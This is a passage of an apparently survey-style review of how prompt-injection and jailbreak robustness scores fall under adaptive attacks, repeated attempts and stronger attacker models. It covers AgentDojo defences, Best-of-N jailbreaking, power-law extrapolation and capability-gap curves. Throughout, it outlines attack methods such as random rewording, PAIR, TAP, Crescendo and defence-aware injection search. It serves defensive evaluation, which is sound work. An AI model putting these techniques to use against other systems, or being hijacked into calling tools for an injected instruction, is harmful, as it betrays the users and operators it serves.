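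| MELON (Llama 3.3 70B) | Hidden check | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These numbers don't give a reliable ranking of the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it. They warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. With 80 cases, a figure like PIGuard's 71% also has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way.

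Meta SecAlign is the clearest case of a score collapsing, because the original and adaptive figures both come from AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues have since found a similar but smaller gap on AlpacaFarm, a simpler benchmark, where fixed attacks succeeded against their 70B model 0.5% of the time and GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, so the training roughly halved that attack's success rate. But the training gave almost no protection against the search attack on AgentDojo, which succeeded in 96% of cases with it and 100% without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a trained attacker that finds gaps in the model's defences, although template attacks fail almost completely.

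Nasr and colleagues compare this to adversarial training for image classifiers, which also failed when the training attacks were fixed in advance.

People often use "adaptive" for two different abilities, and MELON's two figures illustrate the difference. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if it knows how the defence works, and "iterative-adaptive" if it revises its attack after seeing the results of earlier attempts. The attacker that reached 76% had feedback but hadn't been told about MELON. It happened to find injections that triggered tool calls in the real run but not in the summarising run. An attacker with full knowledge of the paper and the code quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and reached 95%. MELON's design is public, so 95% is the more relevant figure under Kerckhoffs' principle.

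### How much protection remained?

A defence can help even if the ASR stays high, so measuring its effect requires comparing the defended and undefended systems under the same attack, as the re-tests of image classifiers did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack had an ASR of 100% with no defence, 99% with Spotlighting and 71% with PIGuard.

Some of the defences did better on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. Prompt Sandwiching and MELON lowered the rate slightly, to 69% and 71%. PromptGuard made no difference, and the rate with Protect AI was higher, at 81%, though that test left out some of the cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would produce high success rates here too, but they didn't test this. They also found that results vary a lot between runs,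 and each of these figures comes from a single run per case.

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in all eight configurations, including the undefended one. Anyone using only that test would have given every configuration a perfect robustness score and couldn't have told a useful defence from a useless one.

Some of the defences that gave protection also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. This fell to 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI, and to just under 60% with Model Armor or MELON. The filters also tend to block harmless content. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the filters' small benefit would survive if developers tuned them to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Prompting barely affected ordinary tasks on this model, but it also gave almost no protection.

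### People against the search algorithm

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges combined a model, a task from AgentDojo and in some cases a defence. Participants wrote the text to plant in the agent's data and watched its reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know the model's real name or whether there was a defence. They beat every challenge, and their successful attacks included 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

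The search attack was also tested on 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people could try each one, while the search attack had a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore better evidence for using many attackers with different ideas than for the claim that a typical expert beats the algorithm. Automated attackers have also improved since this 2025 result, as a later section explains.

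The competition is also a good example of how the choice between counting attempts and counting goals can change the conclusion. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. Measured per submission, MELON looks excellent. But someone who can submit hundreds of attempts needs only one to work, and MELON lost every challenge it was in. (The submission rates use a stricter rule, under which the agent also had to finish the user's own task.)

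For other defences, a higher share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting seems unlikely to have made the model that much more vulnerable. Participants varied widely in skill and effort and could choose which challenges to work on, so the two groups of submissions probably weren't equivalent.

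### Other teams' results

Nasr and colleagues chose both the defences and the attacks, but other teams have found similar gaps. In an early example, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked the leading chat models of the time. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each harmful request, and needed no gradients. With 50 requests and GPT-4 as the judge, they reported 100% success on every model, including Llama 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 38%.

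R2D2 is the most informative of the models Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked, because its developers had trained it specifically to resist GCG. The attack success rate against it rose from 61% in earlier tests to 100% when they used a different type of prompt. Adversarial training for image models can also fail against attacks that weren't used in training. The size of these jumps is uncertain, because the earlier figures for R2D2 and the larger Llama 2 models were based on different sets of requests and sometimes different judges. GPT-4 also misclassified several answers from Claude 2.1 as successful jailbreaks.

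*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test that avoids some of these problems. The test used an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then measured how well the attacks worked on tasks they had held back.

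The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Holding back tasks addresses the objection that in adaptive testing the attacker may have tuned the attack to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), although the team had developed them only in Workspace. These figures are for one attempt per case. In a separate test, CAISI found that repeated attempts raised success rates further.

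This version of Claude had been much more resistant to the old attacks than its predecessor, but its 11% ASR on those attacks was a poor predictor of how well a few skilled people could attack it.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used 100 cases and gave the attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defence. Without a defence, fixed injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% of the time against the Llama agent. Fine-tuning on attacks cut the Vicuna rate to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents.

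Part of that rise comes from using an optimised attack instead of a plain one. But Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of adapting to the defence for two defences designed to stop optimised strings. One filters out text with high *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability, because the strings that GCG produces usually look like gibberish. The other paraphrases incoming text to break up carefully chosen sequences of tokens. Both columns below use optimised strings, but only those in the second are adapted to the defence.

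| Defence and agent | ASR, optimised without regard to the defence | ASR, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

A tester who ran GCG on its default settings would therefore have reported that paraphrasing stopped 92% of attacks on the Llama agent. This directly supports the view that generic optimisation isn't an adequate test, even with a lot of computing power.

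The attacks were weaker in a small check on AgentDojo, where the agent reads much longer texts. The attack success rate rose from 6% to 56% with no defence, from 6% to 44% with a warning in the prompt, and from 0% to 31% with a language model as detector. The detector may have helped, but there were only 16 cases, so the higher rates represent nine, seven and five successes.

More recently, He and colleagues re-tested seven of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the rise was 11.5 percentage points.

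The two columns in that study aren't quite comparable, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable. Selecting vulnerable cases should make the gap look larger, so it can't explain why the gap is smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. The attackers, their budgets and the target models all differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the smaller gap.

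He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Each of their six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. This is a better test than most of the original twelve defences had, but RETA's developers chose the attacks themselves, so a stronger attacker might do better.

### Why testers went back to fixed attacks

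The need for adaptive testing was well known by 2020, yet many later defences relied on static tests. Nasr and colleagues blame the lack of a good automated attacker. With images, an algorithm such as projected gradient descent could break most defences more effectively than any person could, and it needed so little computing that a researcher could run a serious test in an afternoon. Researchers expected to repeat this success with language models, but the automated attacks they built were slow, needed a lot of computing and tuning, and often did worse than expert humans.

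Many researchers then resorted to reusing prompts from earlier work or running a generic algorithm with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that this left evaluation worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

Running every attack on all 420 cases would have been too expensive, so He and colleagues limited their adaptive tests to 40. Jain, Hartmann and Li report in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected before the evaluation starts.

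Fixed attacks let two teams run the same test and compare their results. Nasr and colleagues gave up that advantage by choosing a different attack for each defence.

### Do filters still stop unskilled attackers?

The usual argument for keeping filters is that most attackers aren't experts. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, saying that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, so they are useful as one part of a larger defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also see value in such defences as one layer among several, but argue that no defence inside the model can guarantee safety.

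The argument is reasonable for some threat models. Someone who hides a line of copied text in a résumé probably never learns how the screening system responded, so they can't refine the attack. The attack success rate under fixed attacks may be the more relevant figure for that kind of attacker.

But the evidence that filters stop even these attackers is mixed. AgentDojo's standard template is the sort of attack that an unskilled person might copy. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Model Armor, 26% with PromptGuard and 15% with Protect AI. Only PIGuard stopped it completely, but PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

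Unskilled attackers can also copy attacks from skilled ones. CAISI's new attacks worked in environments they weren't written for, so someone with little expertise could probably have reused them. Unless developers keep updating a filter, it protects against copied attacks only until a better attack circulates.

### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences exclude systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content. In most of their test scenarios an injection couldn't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These systems suit a narrower range of tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do next.

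A related approach puts ordinary program code between the model and its tools, to allow or forbid each action under a fixed policy. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on a small Qwen model. It cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get round it had a success rate of 2.6%. That is encouraging, but they tried only one such attack, written by hand, on a weak model, and didn't try an optimised one.

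*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, revising its strategy along the way. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was a check in the application's own code, which inspected each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking a response for leaked secrets is a much narrower task than deciding whether an email or a payment is what the user wanted, so this result may not extend to agents in general. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the headline results for agent defences outside the model still come from static benchmarks.

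## How much does the score depend on attempts and computing power?

Each test in the previous section fixed the attacker's budget, for example at one attempt per case or 800 queries. A larger budget could have lowered the scores, even if the attacker learned nothing and only tried more often. How far a score falls depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty, which a single-attempt score doesn't measure.

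### Success within k attempts

Suppose that a single attempt on case *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and that attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*, so the success rate within *k* attempts, averaged over *n* cases, is:

ASR@*k* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

Suppose every case in suite A has *p* = 0.01, while in suite B a tenth of the cases have *p* = 0.1 and the attack never works on the rest.

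| Attempts per case | ASR, suite A | ASR, suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0% |

If attacks on two test sets succeed on average 1% of the time per attempt, a tester who tries each case once would expect a robustness score of 99% on both. With repeated attempts, the set whose cases are all equally hard is the worst for the defender. If each attempt on a case independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This curve flattens as *p* rises, so for the same average *p*, any spread in difficulty lowers the attack success rate over many attempts.

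Real cases usually differ in difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same *p* of 0.047, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100, so many cases must be much harder than average.

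The formula also works only if the attempts differ. Sending an identical prompt 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies only two sources of difference, randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt and randomness in the target or its defence. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses for each case by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the attempts were different.

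### Best-of-N attacks and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has almost no skill but can make many attempts. The attacker resends a harmful request with random surface changes, such as altered capitalisation, until the model complies. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time, while the attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 altered versions of each and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with 10,000. The attack was also cheap, since a run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and had a 50% success rate.

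Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged answers by hand. Manual review matters more as the number of attempts grows, because even a judge that rarely errs will probably flag at least one harmless answer as a successful attack in 10,000 tries.

For most models, the results roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts *N*:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of cases the attacker hasn't yet broken. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by the same number. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, roughly halving with each tenfold increase.

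The score on a whole test set falls surprisingly slowly as attempts increase. On any one case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, so if it is 10% after 100 attempts, it is 1% after 200. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Attacks succeed on the easy cases first and the remaining cases are harder, so progress on the whole set slows down even though each case follows its own exponential.

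For example, suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of cases still unbroken after *k* attempts is then the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range, which equals 1/(*k* + 1). This share is 1/11 after ten attempts and 1/101 after 100, and it follows a power law with an exponent of about 1. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that an exponent of *b* appears when the density of cases near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. A smaller *b* means that there are more very hard cases and that the unbroken share falls more slowly.

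They checked this against the data from Hughes and colleagues and found exponential improvement on each request. It also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attack success growing faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so this model had no group of very hard requests. The exponent therefore depends on the test cases as well as the model, and adding harder requests to the suite may change it.

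### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Running 10,000 attempts on every case often takes too much computing power, so testers would like to extrapolate from fewer. The obvious method, estimating each *p*ᵢ from the attempts already made and putting it into the formula, underestimates how many cases will fall, because a case that survived every attempt gets *p* = 0 and is predicted never to fall. A case with *p* = 0.001 has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts but a 63% chance of falling within 1,000.

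Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the whole set of cases. One of its parameters, *α*, sets the exponent. Their preferred estimate starts from the success rate measured at *n* attempts:

ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

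With *α* = 0.3, for example, a set with 40% of cases unbroken after 100 attempts would have about 20% unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested their method on HarmBench with three attacks, two models and two judges, using results from 100 attempts to predict attack success at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

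The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. With one attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they succeeded in 92.6% of cases, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A tester who chose an attack from single-attempt results would therefore have chosen the weaker one for simulating an attacker who makes many attempts.

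The power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested five open models with up to 10,000 random variations per request and found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. In Biroli's model, very hard cases are rarer than a power law requires, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. A power law fitted to a small number of attempts would then underestimate the success rate at a large number. Hughes and colleagues found this for the models on which attacks eventually reached high success rates, although their average error for text was only 4.4 points when they used results from 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000. Most of Biroli's tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, but a smaller test with altered characters gave the same pattern.

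None of these fits can show what happens to cases that no attempt has broken. Those cases might have *p* = 0, as in suite B, or *p* = 0.000001.

### Repeated attempts against agents

CAISI also tested repeated attacks on its AgentDojo agent, using five injected tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. Some cases were harder to break than others, because if all had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them.

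Later models show the same effect, to very different degrees. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests). When the agent operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

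Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 comparison with other developers' models. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Comparing 2.0% with 3.1% would make the two models look similar, but when both face 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is ten times as high.

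Such comparisons are often impossible because developers don't publish the same figures. According to VentureBeat, in spring 2026 Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

### Attempts that build on earlier ones

The attackers described so far repeat themselves. Jain and colleagues tested one that learns from its failures, in a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a conference-paper reviewer reading the attacker's rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

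| Scored up to round | Opus 4.6 as defender | GPT-5.4 as defender | Gemini 2.5 Pro as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for round 15, which they have since revised. The combined rate was still rising at round 15, so the round-15 figures are not upper limits. A test that stopped after the first round would have given two of the three models a perfect score.

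Independent attempts probably can't explain the rise. The overall success rate in round 1 was 0.3%. Even if all cases were equally hard, the formula would give less than 5% after 15 rounds, but the measured rate was 11.4%. The round 1 rate comes from only three successes, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but a separate experiment gives clearer evidence. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts. For this kind of attacker, the *k*-attempt formula can badly underestimate the risk.

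The score also depends on the defender's memory. In another experiment, the attacker won 57.4% of contests when each attempt opened a new session, and 31.5% when the defender could remember the earlier rounds. Testers should therefore report whether the attacker can start a new session.

### What should count as the budget?

An attempt can be one quick random edit or a long search by a large model, so attacks with the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computing power. *Fair ASR* (2026) criticizes many jailbreak comparisons for running each method at its original settings, and proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations used by the attacker, target and judge together, which also covers gradient steps that call no outside service. *Fair ASR* argues that this count combines resources with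 different limits, and that outsiders usually can't know the figure for a closed model.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates, in dollars, what an attacker would pay to find a reusable jailbreak that works reliably, including the cost of proving that it is reliable. That cost can be large because a jailbreak that works once may not work again. Hughes and colleagues found that a successful prompt from their attack worked again only about 20% of the time, while Jain and colleagues found that successful sequences worked 67% of the time when replayed against the same model.

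*The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attackers who need any one of *k* attempts to work from those who need all *k* to work. The average success rate for the second group is the mean of *p*ᵢ^*k*, which falls as *k* grows. Someone who wants one harmful answer is in the first group, while someone who sells a jailbreak is closer to the second.

Calls to the target seem the best unit for measuring an attacker's effort against a hosted model, because the provider can count and limit them. For a model with public weights, computing power or money is more informative.

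### Attack computing against adversarial training

Defenders can also use more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computing power both sides used, on models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used classifiers, such as spam filters, because their success is unambiguous and small models can do the task.

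Model size alone was not a reliable defence. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Adversarial training was much more effective. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But with or without that training, the success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power.

Researchers compared the two sides by plotting the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing power the defender used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker must double its own. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who uses four times as much computing power only forces the attacker to use twice as much.

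This compares how fast each side's use of computing power grows, not the totals. The defender trains the model once, whereas the attacker in these tests ran a new search for each input. Larger models also shifted the curves in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually need less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

The hope that defenders can stay ahead by using more computing power depends on attacks resembling those used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial text at the end of the prompt. When they moved the text to the beginning, no model, whatever its size, resisted reliably. An attacker who can change methods may therefore not need more computing power than the defender.

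### Giving the target more time to reason

A defender can also use more computing power by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks. In one test, the attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model give a wrong answer to a sum. For any fixed level of attacker resources, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as reasoning time grew. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

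Extra reasoning gave the model little protection against requests for harmful information when another model kept rewording them. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker could remove the harmful purpose from a request, and the grader would still count the model's answer as a successful attack even though it didn't break the model's policy.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4%. That drop would noticeably slow a person typing prompts, but it would do little to hinder a program that can make a thousand attempts.

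Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in open models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens improved QwQ-32B's robustness to prompt injection from about 35% to 75%, while robustness to harmful requests barely changed. However, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a benefit for harmful requests whose purpose the model has to piece together from scattered text. The share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

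Extra reasoning may mostly help models that are already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when attacked inputs resemble the model's training data, so adversarially trained models benefit most. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that most of the nine reasoning models they tested outperformed ordinary ones over long conversations, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

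Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes the model think less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Providers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. Wu and colleagues showed that longer reasoning can reduce robustness if the attacker can read it. When they counted any forbidden material in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This test is stricter than checking the final answer, and it matters most when the reasoning might reveal a secret.

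### When is a large budget unrealistic?

A score measured over 10,000 attempts is misleading if the provider would have stopped the attacker after 20. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore includes the rate and spacing of a user's attempts in its model of risk.

Detecting attackers can matter more than limiting their speed, because a patient attacker can wait out a speed limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01 and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the probability of success before a ban is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts with no risk of a ban. An attacker with ten accounts has an 84% chance, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can link them.

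A small budget is also realistic for people who hide instructions in résumés, although they may be able to practise elsewhere. None of these limits apply when attackers run an open model on their own computers. Someone who wants to attack a company's email agent can practise on a personal account with the same product.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Someone who sends one planted instruction to each of 10,000 email agents, with an average success rate of 1%, can expect to hijack about 100 of them. The single-attempt rate is the right measure for this kind of attack, and by that measure suites A and B are equally bad.

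## How does a more capable attacker model change the score?

With the same number of attempts, a more capable attacker model usually breaks more cases, which lowers the target's robustness score. The size of the drop also depends on the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) measured both effects in more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since found a similar drop for prompt injection.

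### How the pairings worked

In each pairing, one language model tried to jailbreak one of 29 target models. The attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

The attackers used four published methods. In PAIR, the attacker writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo starts with harmless conversation and moves gradually towards the forbidden request. PAP rewords the request using persuasion techniques and doesn't revise it afterwards. All four imitate what human testers do, so the results may be relevant to them too.

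None of the attacker models refused the task. An ordinary chat model may refuse to help jailbreak another model, so a test with such attackers would measure how often they refuse as well as their skill. Using attackers that don't refuse is also realistic, because anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals out of it.

Panfilov and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The exam doesn't test jailbreaking, so the score is only an indirect measure of how well a model attacks or resists attacks.

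An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any one target, the success rate followed an S-curve. It was close to zero for attackers much weaker than the target, rose steeply when the two were of similar ability, and levelled off near 100% for much stronger attackers. The average is close to a straight line because each target's curve is steep in a different place.

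### The capability gap

The S-curve has a simple formula if exam scores are first converted to *logits*. For a score *p* between 0 and 1, logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because the second improvement halves the number of errors. The capability gap is then:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

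Each target has its own curve. The median fit is:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and the target both score 0.62, the gap between their logits is zero, so logit(ASR) is −0.79 and the ASR is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. If the target stays the same but the attacker scores 0.898, the logits are 2.18 for the attacker and 0.49 for the target, a gap of 1.69. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit(ASR) of 2.13, or an ASR of about 89%.

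| Attacker's exam score | Gap to a target at 62% | Predicted ASR | Predicted robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.90 | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | −0.49 | 16% | 84% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 72% | 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 89.8% | 1.69 | 89% | 11% |

The last row extrapolates beyond the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested, so it deserves much less confidence than the row for equal scores.

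The constants are also specific to this test. More attempts would break more requests, so a budget of 1,000 attempts would presumably raise the −0.79 and shift the whole curve upwards. With 50 requests per pairing, a measured rate of 31% has a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. The trend is much better established than any single point on it, although the 600 pairings are not fully independent, because they reuse the same models.

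### Fixed targets and fixed attackers

A deployed model stays the same while new attackers appear. If the formula is roughly right, a developer who uses an equally capable attacker to test a model that scores 62% would report a robustness score of 69%. Someone who repeated the test a year later with an attacker that scores 72% would get a robustness score of 50%. This score decay comes entirely from the stronger attacker, since the requests, the methods, the number of attempts and the target are all unchanged. The original figure depended on which attacker models existed when the developer ran the test.

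Open-weight releases matter most here. A provider can watch for people using its hosted model to write jailbreaks, but not once they run the model on their own machines. This is a reason to re-test deployed systems after a strong open-weight release.

If the attacker stays fixed and the targets improve, robustness scores rise. For an attacker at 62%, the formula predicts a 31% success rate against a target at 62%, 17% against one at 72% and 9% against one at 80%. A benchmark that keeps the same attacker model for several years would show each generation of targets as more robust than the last. That improvement is real against attackers of that strength. But if attackers and targets advance at the same pace on the logit scale, the gap between them stays at zero, and newer targets are no more robust against the attackers of their own generation, even if the benchmark shows improvement.

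### Where exam scores mislead about the target

Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts from their low exam scores, probably because of heavy safety training. This suggests that the target's half of the gap partly measures something other than capability. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, and the exam score can't separate the two.

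Some of that generation's resistance also held only against particular attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already jailbroken Llama 2 on every request by adapting their prompts to it.

Other evidence also suggests that training matters more than general ability. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that bundles a harmful request with other tasks and can be prepared without access to the target. Among targets with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the training that developers applied after pre-training appeared to matter more for robustness than model size. Howe and colleagues, who used algorithms as attackers, had also found that size alone was an unreliable defence.

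### A 2026 test with prompt injection

The closest thing to a replication is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompt injection instead of jailbreaks and uses much newer models.

The test has 100 scenarios in which an agent calls tools to do a job for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the text that the last tool returns, and tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs the user's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately made most of the attacker's goals harmless, because a model that refuses to steal files may be recognising a crime rather than an injected instruction. An attack succeeds only if the agent's tool call matches the one the attacker wanted almost exactly. A program checks this, so no model has to judge the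 result.

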